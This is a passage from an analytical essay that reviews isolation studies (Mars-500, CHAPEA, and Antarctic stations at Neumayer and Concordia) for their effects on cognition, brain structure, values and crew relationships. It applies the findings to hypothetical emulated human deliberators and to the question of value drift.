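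NASA originally planned three nearly identical CHAPEA missions to collect data from more people. Suzanne Bell, who leads NASA's behavioural health laboratory, told ABC News that the repetition was meant to rule out the "anomaly of a particular crew or individuals" (*NASA's Mars simulator crew emerged after 378 days*). Repeating the mission is the right way to address the weakness of Mars-500, but three crews of four would still be only 12 people. If a problem affects one person in ten, there is a 28 percent chance that none of the 12 would have it. The third mission may also differ from the first two. UA.News' *NASA concludes 378-day Mars simulation mission* reports that NASA is recruiting for a successor programme, which will combine CHAPEA with other simulations and start no earlier than August 2027.

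Researchers can get larger samples by pooling missions, but most of those missions are short. *Social support from different sources and its relationship with stress* combines 64 people from five series of missions, and 52 of them spent only 45 days inside.

### What a simulated mission leaves out and adds

Nobody in these habitats was far from help. Dunn Rosenberg and colleagues put the evacuation time at 30 minutes for HI-SEAS and nine months for Mars. The lack of danger probably made the crews calmer than real astronauts would be, although shared danger can also bring people closer. This difference may not matter much for emulated deliberators, since they might face no physical danger either.

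The freedom to leave probably matters more. Like the switch in Glass and Singer's noise experiments, an unlocked door may have helped the Mars-500 crew even though nobody used it. If it did, the study underestimates what would happen to people who could never get out. Early departures can also make the results look too good. In an earlier Moscow simulation, a man left on day 63, probably because of a conflict at a New Year party. (The woman who left SIRIUS-21 was injured, so her departure is less of a concern.)

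Publicity and pay both give people a reason to stay and to appear well. The Mars-500 crew's names were public, and quitting would have been news. This may have made the men feel less free to leave than the consent form suggested, and less willing to admit to unhappiness. Interaksyon's *Crew from NASA's simulated Mars mission emerges after 378 days in isolation* (2026) quotes Ellis describing her crew as living "in captivity of our own free will". In a 14-day isolation study, *Effects of isolation, crowding, and different psychological countermeasures on crew behavior*, questionnaires showed little sign of growing anxiety, but several people slept less and woke more often, and the crew's faces showed less positive feeling and more anger and sadness. People's own reports are therefore likely to understate the strain, and most of the evidence on mood in Mars-500 comes from such reports.

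The effect of being watched is harder to predict. Cameras covered the common areas in Mars-500, and dozens of research teams wanted measurements. This may have irritated the crew and added to their conflicts with mission control, making confinement look more harmful than it is. But it also gave the men a varied job, an audience and professional psychological support for 17 months. An emulated group running 1,000 times faster than a human would live through the same period in about twelve and a half hours, too quickly for people outside to give it the same attention.

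## Changes in thinking and in the brain during an Antarctic winter

Only one of the six Mars-500 men had serious trouble staying alert, but reacting quickly is a small part of what a deliberator would have to do. The claim that isolation harms thinking could mean that people complain they can't concentrate, that their scores on short cognitive tests fall, that parts of their brains shrink, or that they get worse at judging hard questions, such as whether an argument about values is any good. Poor judgement would damage a deliberation most directly, but the main Antarctic studies measured the other three.

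Complaints from winter crews are the easiest evidence to find. In CIRES's *Winter Brain* (2026), a post on a Colorado research institute's blog, a member of an Antarctic winter crew says from experience that "polar winter-over syndrome is very real". The writer blames a loss of grey matter, the brain tissue that contains most of the neurons' cell bodies, and a fall in the thyroid hormone T3. But nobody can feel grey matter shrink, and the post cites a paper on the subject, so the writer knew what to expect. The writer hopes to recover once the sun, fresh produce, new people and the trip home arrive. These all come within a few months of one another, so a recovery wouldn't show which absence had caused the symptoms.

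### Nine people at Neumayer III

The best-known brain study comes from Neumayer III, a German station on an ice shelf near sea level. In *Brain Changes in Response to Long-Duration Antarctic Expeditions*, Stahn, Gunga and colleagues (2019) followed five men and four women who lived there for 14 months, and compared them with nine controls matched for age, sex and the initial size of the hippocampus, a brain region used in memory and navigation. They were especially interested in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus that produces new neurons in adult animals. Monotony and social isolation slow that production.

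For medical reasons, one of the nine couldn't be scanned. In the other eight, the dentate gyrus shrank by an average of 32 cubic millimetres, or 7.2 percent, a larger change than in the controls. The rest of the hippocampus also shrank, but not by a statistically significant amount. Grey matter fell by 3 to 4 percent in three other places, two of them in the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and weighing options.

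The team also measured BDNF, a protein that helps neurons grow and form connections. Its level in the blood was lower after the first quarter of the stay and had not recovered six weeks after the expedition ended. It fell by an average of 45 percent. People whose BDNF fell more tended to lose more volume in the dentate gyrus ($R^2 = 0.47$).

People who lost more volume did worse on a test of spatial processing ($R^2 = 0.87$) and on the harder version of the Stroop task ($R^2 = 0.82$), in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. Performance did not fall on the easier version or on a timed test of matching symbols to digits. *Sensory Deprivation and the Brain*, a later review, describes the first two results as declines in spatial processing and attention. That description goes slightly beyond the correlations, because people who lost more tissue could do worse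 than their colleagues even if the group's average score stayed level.

These numbers are less precise than they look. The 7.2 percent has a standard error of 3 points, which for eight people gives a 95 percent confidence interval from almost zero to about 14 percent. If the $R^2$ of 0.87 is a simple correlation across the same eight people, its interval runs from 0.44 to 0.98. On the same assumption, the link between BDNF and volume narrowly misses the usual 5 percent significance threshold, which would require an $R^2$ of 0.50. The strongest correlations were also picked from a larger set of tests, which tends to exaggerate them.

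In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *How Extreme Environmental Conditions Affect the Human Brain*, Alexander Stahn urged caution because the study had few participants. His team could not tell which parts of the expedition had acted as deprivation, or rule out causes it hadn't measured. Agreement with animal research makes the result more believable, but a scan measures volume and can't count new neurons. The study is therefore good evidence that something happened to these eight brains, but it tells us little about how large the effect usually is.

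### Scans before and after Concordia

A larger study suggests that most of the loss is temporary. Mathias Basner, who also worked on Mars-500, and David Roalf examined 25 people from two crews who stayed at Concordia for an average of 12.7 months. *Neurostructural, Cognitive, and Physiologic Changes During a 1-Year Antarctic Winter-Over Mission*, a conference abstract, describes a plan to scan each person before the winter, immediately afterwards in New Zealand or Australia, and again six months later. The study also included 25 controls, according to The Week's *Brain scans reveal changes due to exposure to extreme conditions* (2025).

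After the winter, the crew had less grey matter in the hippocampus, the temporal and parietal lobes, and the pallidum, a structure deep in the brain. In Horvath (2025), *Measuring the impact of loneliness and social isolation on our brains*, a University of Pennsylvania article, Basner says that most of the changes had reversed six months after the crew came home. The Week reports that grey and white matter returned to their earlier levels after five months, while *Sensory Deprivation and the Brain* calls the recovery partial. The passage that CIRES quotes from the paper lists the thalamus, which relays signals to the rest of the brain, as an exception to the recovery. Because these accounts differ, Basner's statement that most of the changes reversed seems the safest summary.

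If the middle scan used a different machine from the other two, a difference between scanners could by itself look like a loss followed by a recovery. Researchers can correct for this, but the result depends on how well the correction works. Seeing the same pattern from a single scanner would be reassuring. A group at LMU Munich has since used a mobile scanner to study Concordia crews, with the last measurement planned for May 2025. Peter zu Eulenburg, who leads the group, said the first findings suggest that the brain enters "a kind of resting state" after a long absence of daylight. He said this before the analysis was complete, so these findings are preliminary.

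The recovery suggests that the winter doesn't simply destroy tissue. But emulated deliberators would finish their thinking before leaving isolation, so the relevant scan for them is the one taken at the end of the winter.

### A crew whose scores held up

Two teams tested the 2011 Concordia crew and found no decline in thinking. Barkaszi, Takács and colleagues (2016), in *Extreme Environment Effects on Cognitive Functions*, tested 13 men about every six weeks from mid-February. They had enough data to analyse nine to eleven of the men on each measure. In one task, the men judged whether a tone was short or long while ignoring changes in its pitch. In the other, they reported the direction of an arrow surrounded by other arrows, some of which pointed a different way.

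The men got faster at both. Their typical response to an ordinary tone took 615 milliseconds in the first round and 582 in the sixth. Scalp electrodes showed no significant change in the later brain responses connected with attention, which the team had expected to be impaired. Barkaszi and colleagues concluded that the winter had no negative effect on cognitive activity.

That conclusion is a bit too strong. People usually get faster at a task they repeat, and the study had no scores from before the expedition and no control group to show whether the men would have improved more at home. Still, a severe decline in attention would probably have outweighed a practice effect of 5 percent, so the data count against the idea that a winter at Concordia causes one.

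In *Exercise in Isolation* (2015), Abeln, MacDonald-Nethercott and colleagues gave the men three commercial brain games on an iPod, which tested mental speed, arithmetic and memory for patterns. Eight men completed the study, and their combined scores did not change significantly over seven sessions. The moods of the four who exercised less worsened, but their scores did not drop significantly. With four men in each group, the study could have detected only a large effect.

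Both teams studied the same crew, so their findings are closer to one null result than two. Barkaszi and colleagues cite earlier Antarctic studies with conflicting results, including one that found worse performance, another that found no change and a third that found an improvement. The Neumayer results don't contradict the null ones, since the crew there also held steady on some tests. Neither study of the 2011 Concordia crew included brain scans, so the crew's brains could have shrunk while their scores held up.

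### Test scores and judgement

A collapse in scores on short tests would be serious, since someone who can't hold two numbers in mind will have trouble following a long argument. Stable scores are less informative, because people can keep these basic abilities but lose the patience to use them.

Abeln and colleagues list decision making among the abilities covered by the arithmetic game at Concordia, but players only decide which of two sums has the higher value, which is far simpler than the decisions deliberators would face. They chose games because people in long isolation lose the motivation to keep taking dull tests. That was sensible for measuring ability, but it made the scores less sensitive to a loss of motivation. Deliberators would need to keep working on hard questions that are often dull and offer no score. The loss of enthusiasm described earlier in other Concordia crews could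 therefore harm a deliberation without affecting scores on a three-minute game.

Two of the regions that shrank at Neumayer are in the prefrontal cortex, but this doesn't show that judgement suffered. Those regions have many functions, and nobody knows how a 3 percent loss of volume affects someone's ability to weigh reasons.

A more direct test would be fairly cheap. Before the winter and again near its end, researchers could give crew members unfamiliar arguments with hidden mistakes, along with new evidence against something they believe. A control group at home would do the same exercises in the same months. Graders who didn't know where or when each answer was written would score how many mistakes people found and whether they changed their minds for good reasons. The test would cover only a few hours' thought, but it would be much closer to deliberation than pressing a button when an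 arrow appears.

### Separating the causes

A winter crew faces at least six possible causes at once, and emulated people would share only some of them:

| Possible cause | Neumayer | Concordia | Emulated deliberators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotony | Yes | Yes | Depends on the environment and the task |
| Few people | Yes | Yes | Yes, at high speed-up |
| Darkness | Yes | Yes | Only by design |
| Poor sleep | Likely | Likely | Depends on the model and the schedule |
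| Inactivity | Likely | Likely | Depends on the virtual body |
| Thin air | No | Yes | Only by design |

Thin air is the easiest cause to separate from the others, because the stations differ in altitude. The air pressure at Concordia in 2011 matched that at 3,880 metres on the equator, and the men's daytime blood oxygen was mostly between 89 and 94 percent, compared with a normal 96 to 100. Roalf told Horvath that the stress of living in an isolated, confined and extreme environment is enough to affect brain structure. He may be right, but results from Concordia alone can't establish this, because its crews were also short of oxygen.

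Evidence from mountains is mixed. *Changes in cerebral vascular reactivity and structure following prolonged exposure* reports that six volunteers had lost 2.6 percent of their grey matter after three weeks at 5,050 metres. *The human brain in a high altitude natural environment*, a review, lists a study of 38 climbers whose grey matter stayed stable during 23 days on a 7,126-metre peak. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Modulation of Adult Brain Gray and White Matter to High Altitude*, found that some brain regions were smaller, and others larger, in 16 young adults who had lived on the Qinghai-Tibet Plateau for two years than in people at sea level. Thin air may therefore have contributed to the losses at Concordia, but it can't explain those at Neumayer.

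Poor sleep has the clearest effect on test scores. *The effect of a dynamic lighting schedule on neurobehavioral performance* describes a 45-day simulated mission with 16 crew members. They had far fewer lapses of attention after eight hours of sleep than after five. They also had fewer lapses under lighting that changed through the day than under standard lighting, though this difference was much less certain. They reacted more slowly in the middle third of the mission than in the first.

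Some experiments have separated the effects of isolation from those of lost sleep, though only over three days. According to *On-orbit sleep problems of astronauts and countermeasures*, 72 hours of isolation alone had no significant effect on working memory or attention. People who were also deprived of sleep became slower and less accurate, and by the end their thalamus had shrunk, though their hippocampus had not. Three days is too short to say much about monotony, but the results show that some changes on a brain scan can appear within that time.

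Darkness probably acts partly through sleep. Pattyn, Van Puyvelde and colleagues (2017) reviewed Antarctic research in *From the midnight sun to the longest night* and found that the consistent winter changes were later sleep, more waking and less deep sleep. *Chronotype delay and sleep disturbances shaped by the Antarctic polar night* reports a shift to later sleep at an Argentine station at sea level, where thin air can't be the cause. But Pattyn and colleagues note that at Halley, a British station, crews measured during constant darkness slept better than crews measured in spring and autumn, when the sun still rose and set. This may be because the crews were different.

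The role of inactivity is harder to judge. At Concordia, people who slept better and exercised more lost less grey matter. Exercise may have protected them, or the people who were coping well may have found it easier to exercise.

The remaining possible causes are monotony and the small number of companions. *Brains in space*, a review of spatial thinking on long missions, predicts that monotonous surroundings will be a major cause of trouble, and Stahn and colleagues suggest that both the restricted space and the small group may have mattered. Every winter crew experiences both, so comparing ordinary winters won't separate their effects. The difference matters in a virtual environment, where better scenery might prevent a loss caused by dull surroundings but not one caused by seeing the same dozen people.

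### What an emulation would have to reproduce

An emulated person has to learn in order to deliberate, even just to remember yesterday's argument. Learning requires plasticity, the brain's ability to change its own connections with experience. Linssen and Koene explain that brain activity switches genes on and off, which leads to new connections and the removal of unused ones. An emulation without plasticity would behave less and less like the original person over time.

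Monotony probably acts through the same processes. If a dull life leaves some neural connections little used, the rules that strengthen useful connections may let the idle ones weaken. A good enough emulation would follow those rules too, so a monotonous virtual environment could have the same effect on an emulated person.

This argument shows only that the effect is possible. Monotony may act mainly by slowing the production of new neurons, though scientists disagree about how many new neurons adult humans produce. An emulation might avoid that part of the effect by keeping a fixed number of neurons and learning by changing the connections between them, but it would be somewhat less accurate. If monotony instead changes the connections themselves, the effect will be much harder to remove without interfering with learning.

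Builders of an emulation could leave out other causes of these changes. Linssen and Koene mention limited blood oxygen as something builders might not want to model. Builders could also give a simulated brain normal levels of vitamins and thyroid hormone, regardless of the simulated weather. Sleep is harder to deal with because the brain uses it to store memories. Builders could guarantee quiet nights and a regular dawn, but they couldn't safely remove sleep unless they knew how to replace what it does.

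A cruder solution would be to hold the whole structure of the brain fixed. This would prevent shrinkage, but the person would be much like a patient who can't form new memories, able to follow a thought only for a short time before losing it. They could leave themselves notes but wouldn't remember writing them, and they would spend a subjective century repeating the same short stretch of thinking. Restoring the brain from a backup every few months would cause a milder version of the same problem, because it would erase whatever the person had learned since the last copy.

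More selective changes might work better. Builders could keep simulated BDNF at its level from before the deliberation while leaving the connections free to change. But BDNF influences which connections grow, so this might alter what the person remembers and cares about. The change might also be unnecessary, since a brain that adapts to a small world could shrink in places without the person's judgment getting worse. To find out, builders could run two copies of a volunteer for a subjective year, one with the change and one without, then compare their scores on blind-graded tests of argument.

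## Changes in values and attitudes

After a subjective year, a copy of a volunteer could pass a test of its skill in argument and still want different things than the volunteer does. Psychologists have looked for such changes in astronauts, soldiers at Arctic stations and crews in sealed habitats. They have found some, but the groups were small and the changes often went in opposite directions.

### Mood, attitude, priority and value

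Suppose a crew member stops coming to the shared dinner in month eight. He may be in a low mood, a general feeling that isn't about anything in particular. His attitude to the cook may have changed (an attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view of a particular person, thing or claim). Lack of sleep may have shifted his priorities, the order in which he attends to the things he cares about. Or his values may have changed, so that he cares less about his colleagues' welfare. Most of this research uses the theory of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who treats values as broad goals that guide people across many situations.

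A man who has stopped eating with his group might return after good news, a change of cook or a week of early nights, but none of these would help if he no longer cared about the others. Researchers can therefore sometimes recognise a change in values by waiting to see whether the behaviour outlasts the circumstances. Waiting is less useful in a deliberation, because a low mood can affect a vote in month eight as much as a change in values can, even if everyone feels differently by month ten.

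### Questionnaires and memoirs

Schwartz's theory has ten values. The most important here are power (status and control over others), benevolence (the welfare of people one sees often), universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature), self-direction (independent thought and action) and stimulation (novelty and challenge). The others are achievement, hedonism, security, conformity and tradition. As *Values characteristics of Chinese college students with upper-level learning engagement* explains, the theory places power and achievement, which serve a person's own interests, opposite universalism and benevolence. It also places openness to new experience opposite order and self-restriction.

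The usual questionnaire contains 21 short portraits of people. One, for example, likes to plan freely and not depend on others. Respondents rate how similar they are to each person on a six-point scale. Researchers then average the ratings for each value and subtract the respondent's average for all 21 portraits:

$$c_v = \bar{x}_v - \bar{x}$$

Here $\bar{x}_v$ is the average rating for value $v$ and $\bar{x}$ is the average across all portraits. The subtraction corrects for people who rate every portrait highly, but it also makes each score relative. If a man's power score rises, some other score has to fall, even if he cares about that value as much as before. If he rated every portrait one point lower at the end of a mission than at the start, none of his ten scores would change. The scores would therefore not show a loss of enthusiasm like the one at Concordia if it affected all his values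 equally.

The scores are also imprecise, because only two or three portraits measure each value. *Value priorities and value conflicts in patients with mental disorders*, which used a German version, reports internal consistencies between 0.60 and 0.74, where 1 would mean that the answers about each value agreed perfectly. If one man in a crew of six changes one answer by a point, the crew's average for that value can move by about 0.08.

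The alternative is to read what people have said or written and count their references to each value. This lets researchers study astronauts who never filled in a questionnaire, but what people mention depends on who is asking and who is listening. The two methods give different results even for the values astronauts start with. In *Universal values, coping strategies, and motive images of astronauts*, Brcic coded interviews, journals and oral histories from 46 people who had lived on the International Space Station, and achievement was among the five values they mentioned most. But in *Value dynamics and interpersonal tension among astronauts during International Space Station missions*, Sandal and Smith (2026) gave questionnaires to 12 men on the same station, and achievement scored below average while universalism scored highest. Astronauts talk about achievement in interviews because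 they are asked about their careers. They may also be reluctant to admit on a questionnaire that they like to impress people.

### What astronauts report after coming home

In 2010 Peter Suedfeld, whose earlier work had done much to improve the reputation of the deprivation chamber, and two colleagues published an analysis of 125 autobiographies, interviews and oral histories of astronauts from several countries. The values the astronauts mentioned most often were achievement, enjoyment and self-direction. After their flights, they referred more to universalism, spirituality and power, in the sense of social recognition.

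Smaller groups don't always show the same changes as larger ones. *Universal Values of Canadian Astronauts* compares seven Canadians with 124 astronauts from elsewhere. The Canadians mentioned achievement and tradition less during flight than before or after, and their references to stimulation declined throughout. Universalism was more prominent among them than among the others, so some apparent effects of spaceflight may depend on where astronauts come from.

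Other researchers asked about personal growth directly. For *Positive psychological outcomes of spaceflight* (2006), Ihle, Ritsher and Kanas sent an anonymous questionnaire to 175 people who had been in space. All 39 who replied (22 percent) reported positive effects, most strongly in how they saw the Earth's beauty and fragility. However, people who found space disappointing may have been less likely to fill in a form about its positive effects. *Personal Growth Following Long-Duration Space Flight* (Suedfeld, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) compared 17 retired cosmonauts with 926 survivors of various kinds of trauma. The cosmonauts reported more growth in personal strength and in seeing new possibilities. But trauma survivors are a strange comparison group for highly selected pilots and engineers, and many of the cosmonauts were presumably recalling changes from years earlier.

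The best-known change is the "overview effect", the writer Frank White's name for what astronauts feel when they see the whole Earth from space. Lab Manager's *Psychologists Study Intense Awe Astronauts Feel Viewing Earth From Space* reports that David Yaden and colleagues analysed astronauts' descriptions of the view and found themes such as unity, vastness and connectedness. Analysing these descriptions is a reasonable way to learn what the experience is like, but it can't show how common the experience is, because the team started with people who had written about it.

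None of these studies compared astronauts with similar people who stayed on the ground. Backup crews would have been a good comparison group, since they go through much the same training but don't fly. Without such a group, we can't separate the effects of a flight from those of growing older or becoming famous. Astronauts also have a reason to say that space made them wiser, because their agencies, publishers and lecture audiences like to hear it. Many of them surely mean it, but people who have told a story for twenty years may come to remember events the way they tell them.

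Even a genuine change may not come from isolation. A space mission combines months in a small crew with danger, an extraordinary view and a hero's welcome. Ihle, Ritsher and Kanas found that the changes were unrelated to total time in space, which suggests that something other than prolonged isolation caused them. The view of Earth could be one cause, since even a short flight provides it. However, Suedfeld and colleagues found that cosmonauts who had spent over a year in space were among the most likely to report a greater appreciation of life. So were the oldest men and those who had flown on both Mir and the International Space Station, and with only 17 people, we can't tell which of these factors mattered.

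### Questionnaires in confinement

People in sealed habitats and polar stations don't see Earth from space and get little of the fame that astronauts do. *Personal values and crew compatibility* (Sandal, Bye and van de Vijver, 2011) describes six men on a 105-day simulated mission in Moscow in 2009. *Value diversity and crew relationships during a simulated space flight to Mars* (Sandal and Bye, 2015) reports the Mars-500 crew's monthly answers to the questionnaire used in the 105-day study. *Personal value diversity in confinement and isolation* (Ma, Sandal and colleagues, 2019) covers four people in a Chinese experiment. *Individual Traits, Personal Values, and Conflict Resolution* (Corneliussen, Leon and colleagues, 2017) covers the longest stays, those of ten Danish soldiers at two small military stations in Greenland.

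| Setting | People | Length | Rose | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow, 2009 | 6 men | 105 days | Nothing clearly | Achievement, benevolence, universalism |
| Moscow, Mars-500 | 6 men | 520 days | Self-direction | Tradition, benevolence, stimulation |
| Chinese sealed habitat | 4 people | 180 days | Benevolence | Power, universalism |
| Greenland stations | 10 men | Postings of 26 months | Power | Universalism, but not quite significantly |
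| International Space Station | 12 men | 168–215 days | Power and hedonism, mostly in mid-mission | Benevolence and security, in mid-mission |

Benevolence fell in both Moscow simulations and, for a time, on the space station. This is the most worrying pattern in the table, because people who care less about the colleagues they live with might also listen to them less. But benevolence rose in the Chinese crew and didn't change significantly in Greenland. Ma and colleagues suggest that people may adjust their values to make life in a small group easier. That explanation is plausible for a crew who came to care more about one another, but it would be less convincing for the Moscow crews.

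Sandal and Smith's study is the most useful on timing. The men answered the questionnaire 60 days before launch, about once a month in orbit, and 7 to 10 days after landing. Benevolence was lowest around the middle of the mission and then recovered. Judging from the rounded coefficients in the paper, it dropped by between a quarter and half a point on the six-point scale. However, in the middle of a typical mission, three of the station's six crew members were replaced and a new commander took over. Sandal and Smith point out that the men may have been adjusting to new colleagues, so the dip might not be an effect of isolation. Power was the only value that was noticeably higher after the mission than before it.

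The results from the 105-day crew are weaker than they look. Average benevolence, universalism and achievement had correlations with time of −0.81, −0.85 and −0.89 across six rounds of questionnaires, which shows that the averages fell fairly steadily but not how far. This crew and the Mars-500 crew also mostly changed in different directions on other values. Stimulation and tradition tended to rise over the 105 days but fell over the 520, while self-direction did the opposite. Benevolence is the only value that clearly changed in the same direction in both crews.

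Some of the changes seem to reflect what the crews lacked. Two of the men in the 105-day simulation disliked the food so much that they lost a lot of weight, and hedonism went up among those who had trouble with the diet. A hungry man who rates pleasure more highly hasn't necessarily changed his mind about what makes a good life. Sandal and Smith describe two ways surroundings can alter values: people may give more weight to what they lack, or, as they consider more common, downgrade goals they can't pursue where they are. The second could explain why the Mars-500 crew came to care less about novelty after months in the same rooms. So could low mood, since several of the men told interviewers that they had felt low and lacked energy in the final quarter.

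Caring less about things that are out of reach helps an astronaut, who comes home after six months, but it would be dangerous in people deciding what should happen to everyone else. A comfortable virtual town might have no children, wilderness or strangers in need. People who lived there for a century might come to care less about all three simply because they couldn't act on that concern. They probably wouldn't accept that as a good reason for their values to change, so the change would be value drift by the definition used here.

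Universalism is the value most relevant to a deliberation about humanity's future, and the two methods give different results for it. It rises after spaceflight in memoirs and interviews, but on questionnaires it fell in the 105-day crew and the Chinese crew and didn't change significantly on the space station. Among the Danish soldiers it went from 0.18 to −0.20, which narrowly missed significance ($P = 0.059$). The difference may come from the setting, with the view of Earth from space increasing people's concern for humanity and confinement reducing it, although the men on the space station had that view and showed no significant increase. Sandal and Smith suggest that their follow-up, at most ten days after landing, may have been too early to detect one. An equally simple explanation is that astronauts express more concern for humanity in public than in their private ratings.

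The soldiers came home without a parade, yet their average score for power rose from −1.41 to −0.68, so fame is not the only thing that can raise it. Power remained one of their least important values, though, and their overall ranking hardly changed. Two of the ten had already spent a year in Greenland when the study began. All ten were aged between 24 and 33 and some way into a military career, so they might have become more interested in status even if they had stayed at home. Corneliussen and colleagues had no comparison group that could rule this out.

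### Persuasion under sensory deprivation

The crews' values changed without anyone trying to change them. Researchers in the deprivation laboratories of the 1950s and 1960s deliberately tried to change their subjects' attitudes and beliefs, though not their values.

The McGill group played students recorded talks arguing that telepathy, ghosts and other psychic phenomena were real. Both the students isolated in cubicles and those outside became more inclined to believe this, but the isolated students changed more. Afterwards, some of them borrowed library books on the subject or worried about seeing ghosts. Suedfeld kept volunteers in darkness and silence for about a day and played them favourable material about Turkey, a country few of them had strong views on. Their attitudes also changed more than those of people who heard the same material in normal conditions, especially if they tended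 to think in black-and-white terms. Thomas Myers and colleagues ran similar experiments on American soldiers who spent up to four days in dark, quiet cubicles. The isolated men were keener to hear the recordings, but it was mainly the less intelligent ones who were easier to persuade.

There are two main explanations for the effect. People with nothing to listen to may want to hear anything at all. Students at McGill repeatedly asked for dull recordings, including an old stock-market report. Or deprivation may disturb people's thinking, so that they can't come up with objections. If emulated deliberators only wanted something to hear, a good library would solve the problem, but it would help much less if they could no longer think of objections.

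These experiments are weak evidence about a well-made virtual town, where nobody would be kept lying in the dark. Most volunteers also cared little about the topics, and a person who was persuaded to like Turkey might not be persuaded to accept torture. But deliberators running at high speed could easily depend on a single channel for all their news of the outside world, such as a briefing written by the designers or an AI that summarises the news. They would then have no independent source to check it against, and they might read the same summary many times. Even an honest editor would influence them by choosing what to include.

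Designers could test whether a group's conclusions depend on its briefing by making two copies of the group and giving them briefings that argue for opposite conclusions. If each copy agreed with its own briefing, the designers would have reason to distrust both results. If both copies reached the same conclusion, the deliberators were probably weighing the arguments. The test would only work for questions where someone can write a good briefing for each side, but that includes most disputed questions about values.

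### Drift and learning

People can also change their values for good reasons, and the purpose of a long deliberation is to let them. Preventing all change would defeat that purpose, so designers need some way to tell learning from drift.

Armstrong's safer alternative to ten thousand years of moral thought was to have ten copies of him each spend a subjective week on a set of ten theorems and return proofs or counterexamples. A week is much shorter, since ten thousand years is more than half a million weeks, but the bigger difference may be that outsiders can check a proof line by line. If a copy became depressed or developed strange views about ghosts, they could still check whether his proof was valid. No such check exists for a conclusion about morality, because the person judging it would use the same values that might have drifted.

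Many useful tasks fall between these two. A copy could spend a week looking for the strongest objection to a moral principle, or working out whether two principles conflict. Outsiders could judge the answer without trusting the copy's values. Armstrong suggested considering how long the thinking takes, what kind of problem it addresses and how much information comes out. Producing a proof or a single objection gives a copy whose values have drifted less opportunity to do harm than producing a complete plan for the future. But some moral insights may come only after years of thought, and a series of one-week tasks could miss them.

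The definition of value drift used here relies on what a person would accept on reflection, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith has argued that this is harder to pin down than it looks. His target is the view that what you should value depends on what an idealised version of you would value, for instance one with full information and unlimited time. There are many ways to idealise a person, and they may lead to different values. Someone has to choose between them, and Carlsmith considers three ways of doing so:

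- **Choose a procedure that is best for everyone.** Full information is the obvious candidate, but knowing all the facts doesn't settle which of your conflicting values should win. The order in which you learn them may also affect where you end up.
- **Choose the procedure you favour now.** You may be torn between several. This also makes your present view of how to reflect immune to correction, although you could be wrong about that too.
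- **Choose the procedure your idealised self would favour.** This is circular, because you need to know how to idealise yourself before you can ask. It's also too easy to satisfy, because someone who has been successfully brainwashed may be grateful for it.

Carlsmith gives the example of an altruist who learns that reading a certain novel would turn her into an egoist. The novel contains no false statements or errors in logic. She would call the change brainwashing before reading it and insight afterwards. Carlsmith concludes that no process of idealisation has special authority to settle which it is. People can choose to trust some processes more than others, but they have to take responsibility for that choice.

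One reasonable reply is that many different procedures might agree, at least on some questions, which would make the choice between them less important. Carlsmith accepts that this could happen but sees no guarantee of it. Another, suggested by a commenter on his essay, is to improve people in small steps, with each version approving the next. That would rule out sudden changes that the earlier person would have rejected, but a long series of approved steps could still lead to a result that the first person would have hated.

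If Carlsmith is right, we have to specify whose reflection we mean by "on reflection". Asking people after the change is a poor test, since nearly everyone approves of their current values. Asking them beforehand is stricter, but it could rule out insights they couldn't yet appreciate. Carlsmith also discusses whether a process would have worked whatever its message, which would count against it. The experiment with opposing briefings tests this. Failing this test isn't decisive, though, because people come to love whichever town they grew up in, and few regard that as brainwashing.

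Suppose an astronaut returns from six months in orbit and says she now cares less about nations. Perhaps she worked with people from a country she had distrusted and found them honest and competent. Before the flight, she would probably have agreed that this was a good reason to reconsider, so the change looks like learning. Her values may not even have changed, because she may always have cared about people's welfare and now believes that national loyalty does less for it than she had thought. The change looks like drift if instead her interest in her own country faded because she couldn't vote, see her family or follow the news.

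The effect of the view from the window is harder to judge. It gave the astronaut almost no new information, since she already knew that borders aren't visible from space. Their invisibility doesn't show that nations are unimportant, since laws are invisible too. But people often know a fact without appreciating it. Carlsmith mentions someone who knows that a donation would save several lives but would only want to make it if he imagined those lives vividly. Perhaps the astronaut had always known that foreigners mattered as much as her neighbours, but only felt it when she saw the whole Earth at once. Or perhaps awe exaggerates whatever people happen to be thinking about. If the feeling fades after a year at home, that doesn't settle the question, because being at home may be what distorts her judgement.

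Someone whose view of nations changed while she was away can discuss it with people who never left. They can ask whether she has overlooked what nations do for people, such as running hospitals and holding elections, and she can see whether her new view withstands their objections. Deliberators who had all spent forty years in the same virtual town would have no such outsiders to consult, unless the designers had kept copies of them from the first day and were willing to run those copies.

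## Tension, scapegoating and subgroups in small crews

Deliberators without outsiders would have to rely on one another to notice when somebody's values had drifted or an argument had gone wrong. They can only do this if they keep talking and can disagree without suffering for it. Crews in polar stations and mock spacecraft often struggle with both, but some get through a whole winter without splitting into factions.

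Four kinds of trouble are easy to confuse, with one another and with more ordinary problems:

| Term | Meaning | What would show it | What could look the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tension | Strain between people who have to deal with one another | Reports of irritation that rise along with visible arguments or avoidance | Tiredness or low mood with another cause |
| Subgroup | Members who keep mostly to themselves within a larger group | The same people together month after month, in ratings or contact records | Colleagues on the same shift |
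| Scapegoat | Someone whom others blame for more than they did | Blame that exceeds the person's part in events, according to an independent record | Justified anger |
| Displacement | Directing tension that arises inside a group at an outside target | Worse ratings of outsiders when tension inside rises, although the outsiders behave as before | Justified complaints, or a bad week that spoils every rating |

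The evidence for tension and subgroups is much better than the evidence for scapegoating and displacement, largely because hardly any studies have kept an independent record of who did what.

### One core or several cliques

*Social roles and the evolution of networks in extreme and isolated environments* (Johnson, Boster and Palinkas, 2003) compared three crews that wintered at the American South Pole station in different years. Every month, crew members rated from 0 to 10 how much they interacted with each colleague. The researchers used the ratings to map each crew, linking two people only if the value was above 4. They then looked at whether each crew formed a single core, with a few looser members around it, or several separate cliques. Their chapter on the same crews, *Informal Social Roles and the Evolution and Stability of Social Networks*, gives more detail.

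They also gave each crew member 11 informal roles, such as clown, peacemaker and social director, and asked which colleagues fitted them. These labels came from interviews with people who had wintered there before. The three crews, which the researchers called A, B and C, turned out very differently:

| | Crew A | Crew B | Crew C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network in October | One group | Partly divided | Three subgroups |
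| Work leader | Everyone named the station manager | Most named the station manager | Three people, including the manager, with only moderate agreement on each |
| Clown | Several, one of whom linked the scientists to the trades | Three, with wide agreement | One, with moderate agreement |
| Morale | Dipped slightly, then rose from August | Fell, then recovered at the end | Fell steeply, then recovered somewhat at the end |

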